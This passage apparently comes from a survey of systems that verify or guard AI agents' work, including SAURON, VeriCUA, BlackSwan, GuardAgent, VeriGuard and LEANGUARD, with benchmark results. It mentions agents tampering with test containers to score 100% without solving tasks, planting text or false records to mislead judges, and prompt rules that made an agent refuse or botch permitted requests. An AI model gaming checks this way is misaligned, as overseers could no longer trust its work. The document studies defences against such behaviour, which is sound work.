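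Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) take a similarly cautious approach in *VeriCUA*. Their verifier treats a file search without a match as weak evidence and marks a requirement as unmet only after two separate checks refute it.

When SAURON runs out of budget, it marks any undecided criteria as unmet and adds a note that evidence is missing. Sanayei and colleagues call this the conservative default, but abstaining would be clearer, because a user who reads only the verdict will see a failure that SAURON hasn't established.

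### Results on Scale AI's own data

The main test used 100 runs by a personal assistant built on Claude Opus 4.8. Two people graded each of the 2,586 criteria. They agreed on 95% of them, and a senior annotator settled the rest. About 30% of the criteria were unmet, and the F1 scores below measure how well each verifier identified them. Every verifier used GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Verifier | Can read the final state | Can read the log | F1 | Total cost |
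|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAURON | Yes | Yes | 0.96 | $298 |
| Gandalf | Yes | No | 0.92 | $388 |
| Archipelago | Yes | No | 0.92 | $2,058 |
| Autorubric | No | No | 0.65 | $76 |
| Agent-as-a-Judge | Yes | Yes | 0.52 | $235 |

SAURON cost 23% less than Gandalf, the strongest of the others. It passed 21 criteria that people had marked unmet and rejected 44 that they had marked met, while Gandalf passed 43 and rejected 78. Agent-as-a-Judge's low score shows that access to both sources isn't enough. That system follows a fixed routine designed for programming tasks and wrongly rejected 1,093 criteria.

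SAURON had the highest F1 with all eight underlying models, but its average lead over Gandalf was only 0.03. The choice of model made a much larger difference to the cost. With GPT-5.6 Luna, a small model, SAURON scored 0.91 for $7.80. That is almost as good as Gandalf with GPT-5.6 Sol, at about a fiftieth of the price.

Part of SAURON's lead over Gandalf comes from access to the log. The lead was 0.07 on criteria about what the agent did and 0.03 on criteria about the outcome.

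These results need independent confirmation. The runs come from Scale AI's internal collection, and all involve the same agent doing the same kind of work. However, Sanayei and colleagues finalized the prompts and budgets using 50 other runs before the test, which reduces the risk that they tuned the system to the test data.

### Planted faults and an outside benchmark

For a second test, the team edited recorded runs to plant faults and compared each with a clean version. The 637 pairs covered 13 kinds of fault. In one kind, a tool reports that it saved a value but the value is missing from the final state. SAURON detected 97% of the faults and raised false alarms on 2% of the clean versions. Gandalf, given the full log, detected 74% and raised false alarms on 7%.

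The gap was largest where the log and the final state disagreed. In tests for missing saved values, Gandalf with the full log flagged clean versions slightly more often than faulty ones, even though it had access to both the log and the final state. SAURON made no errors on these tests. It did worst on tool calls moved to after the agent's final reply, where its detection rate exceeded its false-alarm rate by 69 percentage points. A program can check the order of two events perfectly, so the errors probably arose earlier, when the investigator chose which events to cite.

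The 97% probably overstates how well SAURON would detect unexpected faults, because each test gave the verifier a criterion aimed at the fault, such as "the specified call occurred before the final reply". Sanayei and colleagues also acknowledge that the test doesn't show how well SAURON would handle an agent trained to deceive it. Text that an agent plants in a file or the log could still mislead the model judges.

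The third test used TRAIL, an existing public benchmark with 841 errors that people had marked in the logs of other agents. On the larger part of TRAIL, SAURON found 73% of the marked locations on average, compared with 55% for the better of two other verifiers. On the smaller part, which contains programming tasks, it found 43% and named both the right place and the right kind of error only 10% of the time. It still did better than the others, but it cost about twice as much, because ruling out an error can mean reading the whole log. These measures count only the marked errors that a verifier finds, so naming many wrong places doesn't lower its score.

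### What the components contributed

Sanayei and colleagues removed or replaced parts of SAURON on a set of 860 decisions, where the full system scored 0.96.

| Change | Effect on F1 | Cost compared with full system |
|---|---|---|
| No access to the log | −0.15 | 1.00 |
| Whole log in the prompt instead of searches | +0.01 | 3.03 |
| No model judge for claims | −0.03 | 0.66 |
| No program checks; the model judge checks every claim | 0.00 | 1.01 |
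| No checking of claims at all | −0.03 | 0.60 |
| A separate investigation for each criterion | −0.01 | 1.63 |

Restricting the verifier to searches cut the cost by two thirds but didn't improve accuracy. The program checks made no measurable difference either. Exact claims were rare in this set, and the model judge handled them well. There are still good reasons to prefer programs for such claims, but this experiment gives no evidence that they reduce errors.

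Removing the log had a large effect partly because of how the team built the set. About 40% of the decisions came from the planted-fault test, and many of those faults are visible only in the log. The effect would probably be smaller in ordinary use.

The team also reviewed all 65 criteria from the main test on which SAURON disagreed with people. SAURON read the criterion more strictly in 48 cases. For example, it rejected a report that gave a billing date of "May 22" because the criterion required May 22, 2026. It was more lenient in six cases, accepting, for example, separate debt payments of $1,470 and $570 in place of a stated total of $2,040. By the team's count, all but three disagreements were about how to read the criterion. Once a system handles evidence reliably, most of the remaining errors come from the wording of the question, and Ren had the same trouble with formal goals.

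### What the screen shows and what the app stored

Sun and colleagues, at Google and the University of Hong Kong, built VeriCUA to check agents that operate apps through the screen. An edit can appear on the screen even if the app never saved it, so the verifier has to distinguish what each kind of observation can establish. The software that runs the verifier's tools labels every result based on the tool and the source, and the model can't change these labels.

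| Action | Label | What it can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Read the agent's reasoning and actions | Asserted | What the agent attempted or claimed |
| View a recorded screen from before an action | Asserted | What the agent was about to do |
| View a recorded screen from after an action | Attested | What was visible at that moment |
| Take a new screenshot | Attested, volatile | What is visible now |
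| Read a file or query a database | Attested, persistent | What the app has stored |

Asserted evidence can suggest where to look, but it can't establish that the agent met a requirement. VeriCUA treats the agent's recorded actions as asserted evidence because a record of pressing "Save" doesn't show that the app saved anything. SAURON gives the log more weight, which makes sense when the criterion concerns what the agent did rather than what resulted.

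When VeriCUA has access to the device, one persistent read can confirm a requirement. The verifier abstains if the evidence is too weak to confirm or refute the requirement. A model still interprets many of the readings, so the labels limit its mistakes but don't prevent them.

Sun and colleagues compared VeriCUA with a model that judged the final screenshot and with a script that a model wrote to inspect the device. All three used Gemini 3 Flash. The benchmarks' official checkers supplied the correct answers.

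| | AndroidWorld (phone apps) | OSWorld (desktop) | ScienceBoard (scientific software) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, screenshot judge | 78.4% | 73.4% | 71.6% |
| Accuracy, generated script | 82.4% | 75.9% | 76.9% |
| Accuracy, VeriCUA | 90.5% | 79.5% | 86.4% |
| Failed runs accepted, generated script | 16.9% | 25.9% | 21.7% |
| Failed runs accepted, VeriCUA | 7.7% | 13.9% | 5.4% |
| Runs on which VeriCUA reached a verdict | 82% | 78% | 70% |

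The accuracy figures count an abstention as a verdict of failure, which helps VeriCUA when most runs fail. On ScienceBoard, only 23.7% of runs succeeded, so rejecting every run would score 76.3%, about the same as the generated script. Abstentions made up roughly a quarter of the VeriCUA verdicts counted as correct there. When VeriCUA reached a verdict, it was right 91.6% of the time, which is a fairer measure of its reliability.

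The official checkers were sometimes wrong too. Sun and colleagues estimate that about 18 of VeriCUA's 28 false acceptances on OSWorld were runs that the official checker had wrongly marked as failures.

On AndroidWorld, VeriCUA reached a verdict on 45% of runs when it could only inspect the screen, and on 82% when it could also read files and databases. It accepted three failed runs in both setups. The added reads mostly turned abstentions into correct verdicts.

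The advantage was much smaller when VeriCUA had only a recording of the run. On a public collection of 1,019 recordings with human labels, its accuracy was 87.2%, compared with 87.0% for a single call to the same model, which had slightly higher balanced accuracy. VeriCUA was clearly more accurate only on the 284 hardest recordings (70.4% compared with 57.0%). It used several hundred thousand tokens per recording, which Sun and colleagues describe as roughly ten times the cost of a single-call judge. Exploration therefore helps much more when VeriCUA can reach evidence that the recording lacks.

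### Read-only code that tries to refute a step

SAURON and VeriCUA examine work after the agent has finished. A verifier can also use read-only operations to check a step that the agent has proposed but not yet taken. ACCORD, for example, looks for evidence that the conditions for a step hold. Oh, Heo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Action Verification Through Conjecture and Refutation for Language Model Agents* that a verifier should instead look for evidence against the step.

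In one example, a user asks an agent to split last night's dinner bill among the people who attended. The agent confirms the amount and finds the guest list on the invitation, so every condition it checks seems to hold. But one guest had cancelled by message. A verifier that looks for ways the guest list could be wrong has a reason to read the messages.

Their system, BlackSwan, handles each step that would change something in three stages:

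1. *Expect*: the model states what the step should achieve.
2. *Suspect*: it lists up to five specific ways the step could be wrong, before it reads anything new.
3. *Test*: it writes Python code that may only read from the apps, and then confirms or dismisses each suspicion or leaves it open.

If the verifier confirms even one suspicion about a step, the agent has to rewrite the step before it can run. Unresolved suspicions don't block it. After three rewrites, the last version runs even if the verifier has confirmed a suspicion about it.

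Oh and colleagues tested this on AppWorld, a benchmark with nine simulated apps for tasks such as payments and messaging. The table shows the share of 417 difficult tasks that the model Qwen3.5-27B completed with and without its extended reasoning mode.

| Agent | With extended reasoning | Without |
|---|---|---|
| No verification | 58.4% | 48.0% |
| ACCORD, as rebuilt by Oh and colleagues | 63.5% | 55.0% |
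| BlackSwan | 84.7% | 81.5% |

No code for ACCORD was available, so the team rebuilt it from its description. ACCORD's original developers reported 69.8%, and BlackSwan's lead over that score is smaller but still large. The agents in the table had one worked example in their prompts. With three examples and no extended reasoning, ACCORD rose to about 69%, so part of its deficit had little to do with how it verifies.

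Another experiment, also without extended reasoning, varied two features of the design independently. The verifier looked either for ways the step could be wrong or for conditions the step required, and it either wrote these down before testing or came up with them during testing.

| What the verifier looked for | Written down first | Formed during testing |
|---|---|---|
| Ways the step could be wrong | 81.6% | 72.7% |
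| Conditions the step requires | 76.0% | 72.6% |

Looking for faults helped only when the verifier wrote its suspicions down first. Writing things down first helped whether or not the verifier was looking for faults. The paper mostly emphasizes refutation, but judging by these numbers, fixing the questions in advance seems to matter at least as much. The evidence contracts for research agents use the same idea.

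The most common error was omitting a required change. Checking proposed steps can't easily catch this, because the agent never proposes the missing one. BlackSwan therefore checks what is still missing when the agent tries to end the task. It blocked the ending in 20.7% of failed tasks and 2.9% of successful ones, while ACCORD, which approves steps by default, blocked it in 1.8% and 4.1%, respectively.

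BlackSwan blocked 54.4% of the steps it examined, compared with 8.4% for ACCORD, and each block requires another draft. BlackSwan generally cost between 1.5 and 9.4 times as much as an agent without verification, depending on the model.

Its rules also cover searches that find nothing. In a separate test in an online shop, the verifier had to leave open any suspicion that no suitable product existed if the only evidence was such searches. The prompt also stated that every task had a matching product in the catalogue, which is useful in the benchmark, but a real shopper's verifier wouldn't have that information.

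### What each kind of operation can settle

| | Text search | Code execution | Database read |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it can settle | Whether certain words occur in a log or file | Whether a calculation is right, a test passes or a condition holds for every item | Whether a record exists and what it contains |
| How it fails | Different wording, results cut short, text planted by the agent | Faulty code, or an environment the agent has altered | Wrong table or filter, or a false record written by the agent |
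| Whether it can be repeated | Yes, on a saved copy | Yes, on a saved copy with the same software and no dependence on time, chance or a network | Yes, on a saved copy; a live database may have changed |
| What it needs to prove absence | The full text and every possible wording | A scan of every item | A complete table and the right filter |

Text search takes the least effort of the ways to find evidence, but it is often the weakest support for a conclusion. A search for "refund issued" may find only the agent's own message, while a database read would show whether the refund exists. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that writes programs to check agents' work. When the agent's record and the database both bear on a requirement, the programs rely on the database, because a message is much easier to fake. If no available evidence can show whether the agent met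 a requirement, the program must report that requirement as unchecked.

The checkers that Veritas wrote for customer-service tasks agreed with the official verdicts with a Cohen's kappa of 0.787, compared with 0.726 for the best of seven general coding agents using the same model. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, Veritas's kappa was only 0.465. Across the systems tested, generated checkers erred mainly by rejecting correct work.

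Running code can establish more than a search can, but only if the agent hasn't tampered with the environment. Zhang and colleagues cite an exploit that scored 100% on three well-known benchmarks without solving a single task. The official checkers ran their tests in a container that the agent could modify, and relied on the output. Working in a scratch copy keeps the verifier from changing the agent's files, but the copy still includes any files the agent has already altered. The tests and the software that runs them should therefore come from a location the agent can't modify.

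Database reads have the same weakness as EviBound's MLflow records if the agent can write to the database. A row recording that a customer confirmed an order doesn't show that the customer did, but the conversation log may show whether they did.

Verification can vary between runs even when each read is repeatable. Sun and colleagues saved the state of each phone after the agent had finished, so every check could start from the same state. On a set chosen to include difficult cases, agreement with the official result still ranged from 75.7% to 79.1% across passes, because the model chose different things to read. Saving the queries and results, as SAURON does in its receipts, at least lets someone repeat the reads behind a verdict.

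Excluding other operations also makes it harder to check requirements about appearance, such as whether text is centred in a video. Code can sometimes help, and SAURON's instructions suggest measuring the positions of words in a PDF to detect overlapping titles, but looking at the result is often simpler. When Sun and colleagues added a pass with visual inspection to three passes based on code and structured data, agreement with the official results rose from 80.9% to 87.0%. Screenshots are also read-only, so there is little reason to exclude them when appearance matters.

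Limiting a verifier to read-only operations is harder to avoid, and it leaves some questions unanswered. Such a verifier can't submit a form to see whether it works, and BlackSwan can't resolve a suspicion that only running the step would settle. A disposable copy of the environment would allow such tests, as long as it can't send real emails or payments. Even reading can have side effects. Reading a phone's clipboard disturbs the screen, so VeriCUA does it last.

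## Checks before an action runs: database access and file edits

A check must run before an action takes effect to prevent harms such as an agent sending a refund to the wrong card or showing a hospital administrator a diagnosis that only doctors may see. A read-only verifier can detect these errors, but only after the money has gone and the administrator has read the diagnosis.

BlackSwan checks actions before they run, but a model decides whether to allow them. EviBound's approval gate also comes before the action runs, but it checks a list of promised evidence, not the action itself. Other systems leave more of the decision to program code and differ mainly in where that code gets its facts.

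### Who may read a hospital record

*GuardAgent* (Xiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) compared ways of controlling access to hospital data. An agent running on GPT-4 answered questions about intensive-care patients by writing code that queried ten databases. Each user was a physician, a nurse or a general administrator, and each role could see only certain databases and columns. The test set had 316 requests, 154 permitted and 162 forbidden. For example, an administrator who asked for a patient's laboratory results should have been refused.

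The main comparison was between three safeguards:

- *Rules in the prompt*: the agent's own system prompt listed what each role could see and told the agent to refuse anything else.
- *A trained screening model*: Llama Guard 3, a later version of Meta's classifier, screened the agent's work.
- *Rules turned into code*: a second agent, GuardAgent, read the rules and the first agent's log. It wrote one list of the columns the user could see and another of the columns the query had used, and a fixed function compared them. If the query had used a column that the user couldn't see, the function refused the request.

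The team also tried a separate GPT-4 call that received the rules but wrote no code. All the results in the table except the Llama Guard row are with GPT-4.

| Safeguard | Requests judged correctly | Forbidden requests stopped | Permitted requests answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules in the prompt | 81.0% | 90.7% | 3.2% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 50.3% | 3.1% | 100% |
| Separate GPT-4 call, no code | 97.5% | 100% | 100% |
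| GuardAgent | 98.7% | 97.5% | 100% |

The prompt rules stopped most forbidden requests, but with them the agent answered only 5 of the 154 permitted requests correctly. Xiang and colleagues had chosen questions that the same agent answered correctly without the rules. Refusals account for less than a third of the failures, since the published rates imply that the agent refused about 45 permitted requests and allowed roughly 100 others without answering them correctly. Xiang and colleagues attribute the drop to the extra burden the rules place on the agent. The effect varies a lot between models. An agent running on Llama 3.3 70B with the same kind of rules answered 59.7% of permitted requests correctly.

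Llama Guard scored barely above the 48.7% that a system allowing everything would get. It was poorly suited to the task because its developers built it to recognise harmful content, such as text about violent crime. The text of a question about a laboratory result is harmless, but whether the system should answer depends on who is asking and what that person's role permits, which a general list of hazards doesn't cover.

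Most of the improvement over the prompt rules came from moving the check out of the agent. Turning the rules into code added only 1.2 percentage points with GPT-4. GuardAgent, which uses code, let four forbidden requests through and refused no permitted ones, while the separate GPT-4 check without code stopped every forbidden request but refused about eight permitted ones. (The 100% published for that check on permitted requests can't be right, because a refused request has no correct answer.) A hospital that cares most about privacy might prefer the check without code.

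Code helped weaker models more, raising accuracy from 92.1% to 98.4% with Llama 3 70B. It also improved the reasons given for refusals. GuardAgent named every forbidden column in 97.5% of the forbidden requests, compared with 67.9% for the GPT-4 call. The task was difficult partly because several databases have a column with the same name. For example, an administrator is allowed to see the patient-stay number in the patient database but not in the database of vital signs. A model reading a long list can confuse the two columns, which a program avoids by storing each column under its database.

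GuardAgent was less reliable when a rule needed interpretation. In a second test, an agent using websites had to follow rules such as not renting a car for a user without a driving licence. With GPT-4, GuardAgent missed 20 of 100 violations. It did worst on a broad rule about searching for films, music and videos, because it often failed to connect the task with the rule.

GuardAgent checks a query after it has run, since the log it reads already contains the answer. The check can still stop a disclosure, because the user hasn't seen the answer yet, but it would be too late to stop a query from deleting a record.

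### Writing the rule once

GuardAgent generates new code for every request. *VeriGuard* (Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues, 2025) instead has a model write the rules as a Python function before the agent starts work. The user or another model call first settles anything ambiguous in the rules. The system then generates tests for the function, and the program verifier Nagini tries to prove that the function meets a set of formal conditions. Once the function passes, it checks each action before the action runs. On the same hospital requests, VeriGuard made no mistakes with any of the three models tested.

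The proof guarantees less than this score might suggest. A model also writes the formal conditions, and Miculicich and colleagues acknowledge that the user has to confirm that those conditions express the intended rule. Ren's formal goals had the same weakness. At run time, another model call reads the agent's text and fills in the function's inputs, such as the user's role. If that call gets the role wrong, even a function with a valid proof will return the wrong verdict.

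In a separate test of attacks on agents, VeriGuard and an ordinary model judge both stopped every attack, but the agents did more useful work under VeriGuard. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, they completed 63.3% of their tasks under VeriGuard, compared with 40.2% under the judge.

VeriGuard's results depended in large part on how it responded to a violation. Agents completed 44.6% of their tasks when it blocked the tool call without explanation, and 63.3% when it also told them which rule the call had broken, so the explanation helps agents find another way to do the task. Blocking is still necessary, because 11.9% of attacks succeeded when VeriGuard explained the violation but let the call run.

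### A refund that needs approval

In *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026), the host (the software that runs the agent) intercepts each tool call the agent proposes and reads the relevant facts from the database and from its own log of earlier events. It no longer relies on a model to supply facts that the database already contains, so the model can't satisfy a rule by asserting that the condition is met.

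The rules are short programs in Lean, the proof language that EG-VAR uses. A call may run only if it meets four conditions:

- At least one rule permits this kind of call.
- Every requirement that applies to the call holds.
- No prohibition applies.
- The host can evaluate all of this without an error. If data is missing or malformed, it refuses the call.

EG-VAR needs a new proof for every answer. Sankar and colleagues instead proved in advance that their program applies any set of rules exactly as the rule language defines them, so each call needs only a quick evaluation. As with EG-VAR, the proof doesn't show that the rules are the right ones.

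The paper's worked example is an exchange, but its rules for a shop also cover refunds. In an invented case, a customer wants to return a $40 lamp:

1. *Proposal*: the agent calls the return tool with the order number, the lamp and the card that should receive the refund.
2. *Facts*: the host finds in the database that the order belongs to this customer and has the status "delivered". Its log shows that the agent identified the customer and looked up the order.
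3. *Refusal*: the log contains no approval from the customer, so the host refuses the call. The agent may have written that the customer approves, or an attacker may have planted a note to that effect in a tool's output, but neither counts as evidence. The host can tell the agent which rule failed and suggest asking the customer.
4. *Approval*: the host shows the customer the exact action, a $40 refund for the lamp to the original card. The customer's approval covers only those details and the current state of the order.
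5. *Second attempt*: the agent repeats the call, and the host finds the matching approval. Before running the tool, it records the call and marks the approval as used.

If the agent changed the card between the fourth and fifth steps, the approval would no longer match. Recording the call before it runs prevents a double refund. If the connection fails and nobody knows whether the refund went through, the agent can't simply send it again.

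Approval is also the part the experiments tested least realistically. A model played the customer, and another model call replaced the approval screen. Some approvals were wrong, including one that left out the customer's limit on a payment. A real screen with a button would avoid that problem, but a company that wants to accept "yes, go ahead" in a chat would still need a model to decide what the customer had agreed to.

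### Fewer violations, and some lost work

The main test used 278 customer-service tasks for a shop, an airline and a telecom company. Five Qwen models, from very small to medium-sized, each attempted every task once without a guard, once with unexplained refusals, and once with refusals that identified the failed rule.

| | No guard | Refusal only | Refusal with reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden calls that took effect | At least 33 | 0 | 0 |
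| Runs that a model judge flagged | 9.7% | 5.6% | 6.5% |
| All tasks completed | 72.7% | 68.9% | 70.9% |
| Shop tasks completed | 73.9% | 65.3% | 66.0% |

The 33 is a minimum because Sankar and colleagues couldn't check customer approval when they replayed the unguarded runs. The zeros follow from the design, since the host runs only the calls its rules allow, and the same rules define a forbidden call. For comparison, the team tried ToolSafe, which uses a guard model to check each call. The number of runs where a forbidden call took effect fell only from 28 to 22 out of 1,390, a drop that could be due to chance.

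The model judge is a somewhat more independent measure because it applied the benchmark's full written policy, including parts that the Lean rules leave out. It found about a third fewer violations when refusals came with reasons. But the judge was one of the five models in the test, and it didn't have all the facts that the host used. For instance, it flagged 18 activations of mobile roaming that were allowed because the customer's phone was abroad.

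Explained refusals lowered overall task completion by 1.8 percentage points, which could be due to chance. Completion of shop tasks fell by 7.9 points, and by 11.9 points in four runs of one model on a smaller set. Some of the loss on shop tasks may be due to a single rule that allows only one change per order. That rule is stricter than the benchmark's own policy and stopped 158 calls across the two guarded versions.

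Giving agents a reason for each refusal raised the share of refused actions they later carried out, after meeting the missing requirement, from 5.5% to 9.1%. Sankar and colleagues also wrote a search for a small change that would make a refused call acceptable. For 64 of 65 refused returns, sending the refund to the original payment method was enough. They ran the search after the experiment, so the agents never received these suggestions.

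A guard can look safe because it prevents useful work, as results on a second benchmark, which includes attacks on agents, show. Attacks in which the user gave the agent a malicious instruction succeeded 57.9% of the time without the guard and 5.9% with it. But Sankar and colleagues had given the agents read-only permission, so completion of legitimate tasks fell from 53.1% to 12.5%. The telecom tasks are better evidence for the guard because they rarely required changes. Completion of those tasks stayed at about 75%, while the success rate of these attacks fell from 55.1% to 2.4%.

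### Edits that land in the wrong place

An agent with permission to edit a file can still damage it. Suppose line 12 of a settings file reads "timeout = 30", and an agent is about to change the value to 60. Before the edit runs, someone adds a line at the top of the file. If the agent then replaces line 12, it overwrites what used to be line 11, perhaps the server's address, and the editing tool reports success.

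The agent could instead tell the tool to find "timeout = 30" and replace it with "timeout = 60". This still changes the right line after the shift. If someone has changed the value to 45, the tool finds no match and returns an error, which signals that the agent needs to read the file again.

Althoubi (2026), in *Look Before You Leap*, calls the overwritten address a silent failure and the error message a clean one. He argues that later checks are bad at finding silent failures. Tests pass if they don't cover the damaged lines, a reviewing model may overlook the damage, and a person can't read every edit a fast agent makes.

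To measure silent failures, Althoubi prepared 640 edits to 224 Python files and specified the correct result of each in advance. Before applying the edits, he changed the files, for example by altering the indentation or adding a line above the target. The table covers edits to a single place in a changed file. All other attempts failed with an error.

| How the edit identifies its target | Correct result | Wrong result without an error |
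|---|---|---|
| Exact text | 17.6% | 0% |
| Text, ignoring differences in spacing | 57.1% | 0% |
| Similar text | 97.7% | 2.3% |
| Text with surrounding lines (a standard "diff") | 37.5% to 53.6% | 0% |
| Line numbers | 0% | 99.1% |

Line numbers fail almost every time because a shift of one line makes them wrong. Function names can fail even in an unchanged file because the tool may edit a different function with the same name, as it did in 12.7% of cases.

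Text matching's record of zero silent errors also depends on the tool refusing an edit when the text occurs more than once. When the tool took the first match instead, about 2% of edits went wrong silently. When it accepted similar text, the silent error rate rose from 2.3% for edits to one place to 39.3% for edits that changed two places at once, because each place then had less text to identify it.

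Althoubi's guard first looks for a single match to the text, ignoring differences in spacing if necessary. Otherwise, it accepts a similar passage only if the similarity is at least 0.90 and exceeds that of the next-best passage by at least 0.20. It made one silent error in 8,320 trials. However, it applied only 51% of the edits to a single place in a changed file, while the looser matching in the table applied 98%. It refuses about 20 more valid edits for each silent error it prevents. This may be worthwhile if the agent only has to read the file again, but Althoubi didn't measure how often agents recover or how long they take.

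He also tested a check on shell commands, the text instructions that agents use to run programs, using 9,930 commands for 482 tools. Checking that the shell could parse each command and that the named program existed caught half of the invalid commands and rejected no valid ones. Comparing the command's options with the tool's help text raised detection to 95.8% but also rejected 10% of valid commands. In every false alarm, the checker had failed to find a real option in the help text. Ignoring one ambiguous kind of option reduced the false alarms to 7% without lowering detection.

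Althoubi recommends blocking a command only if it fails the parsing or program check, and just warning the agent about an unknown option. That seems right. The check usually takes less than three milliseconds, so there is little reason to skip it.

The errors in both tests were artificial. Althoubi also tried 42 commands and 9 edits from a real model, and all were valid, so the study doesn't show how often agents make these mistakes in practice. He argues, plausibly, that tests and reviewers would miss silent errors, but he didn't try either on the damaged files.

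### What only an early check can stop

Only a check before the action can prevent harm from actions that nobody can undo, such as disclosing a diagnosis, sending a message or, in many cases, paying out money. People can undo most damage to files by restoring an earlier version, but someone has to notice the damage first, which is the reason to check edits early. A program could also detect the damage afterwards by comparing the old and new files, if it knows which lines the agent meant to change.

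Checks before an action runs miss some errors. If the agent writes "timeout = 600" when the program needs 60, the edit can change the right line and pass every check on its target. Running the program may be the only way to find the mistake. An approved refund may also fail at the bank, and the host can learn this only from the outcome. Early checks are also weak at catching steps the agent forgot, as BlackSwan's errors showed.

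A check on tool calls also can't stop harm in the agent's reply. In the benchmark that included attacks, 289 attacks succeeded despite LEANGUARD, and the agent didn't change stored data in any of them. Some replies misstated the amount of a bill, and others contained a manipulated diagnosis. A program could compare the amount in a reply with the database before the customer sees the reply, but that would be a separate check on the text.

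Developers can use both kinds of check when an action can run on a copy first. An agent can edit a copy of a file and run the tests there, and the host can replace the original only if the tests pass. A database can hold a change back until a program has checked the result. A system can't show someone a diagnosis provisionally, so the access rules have to be right the first time.
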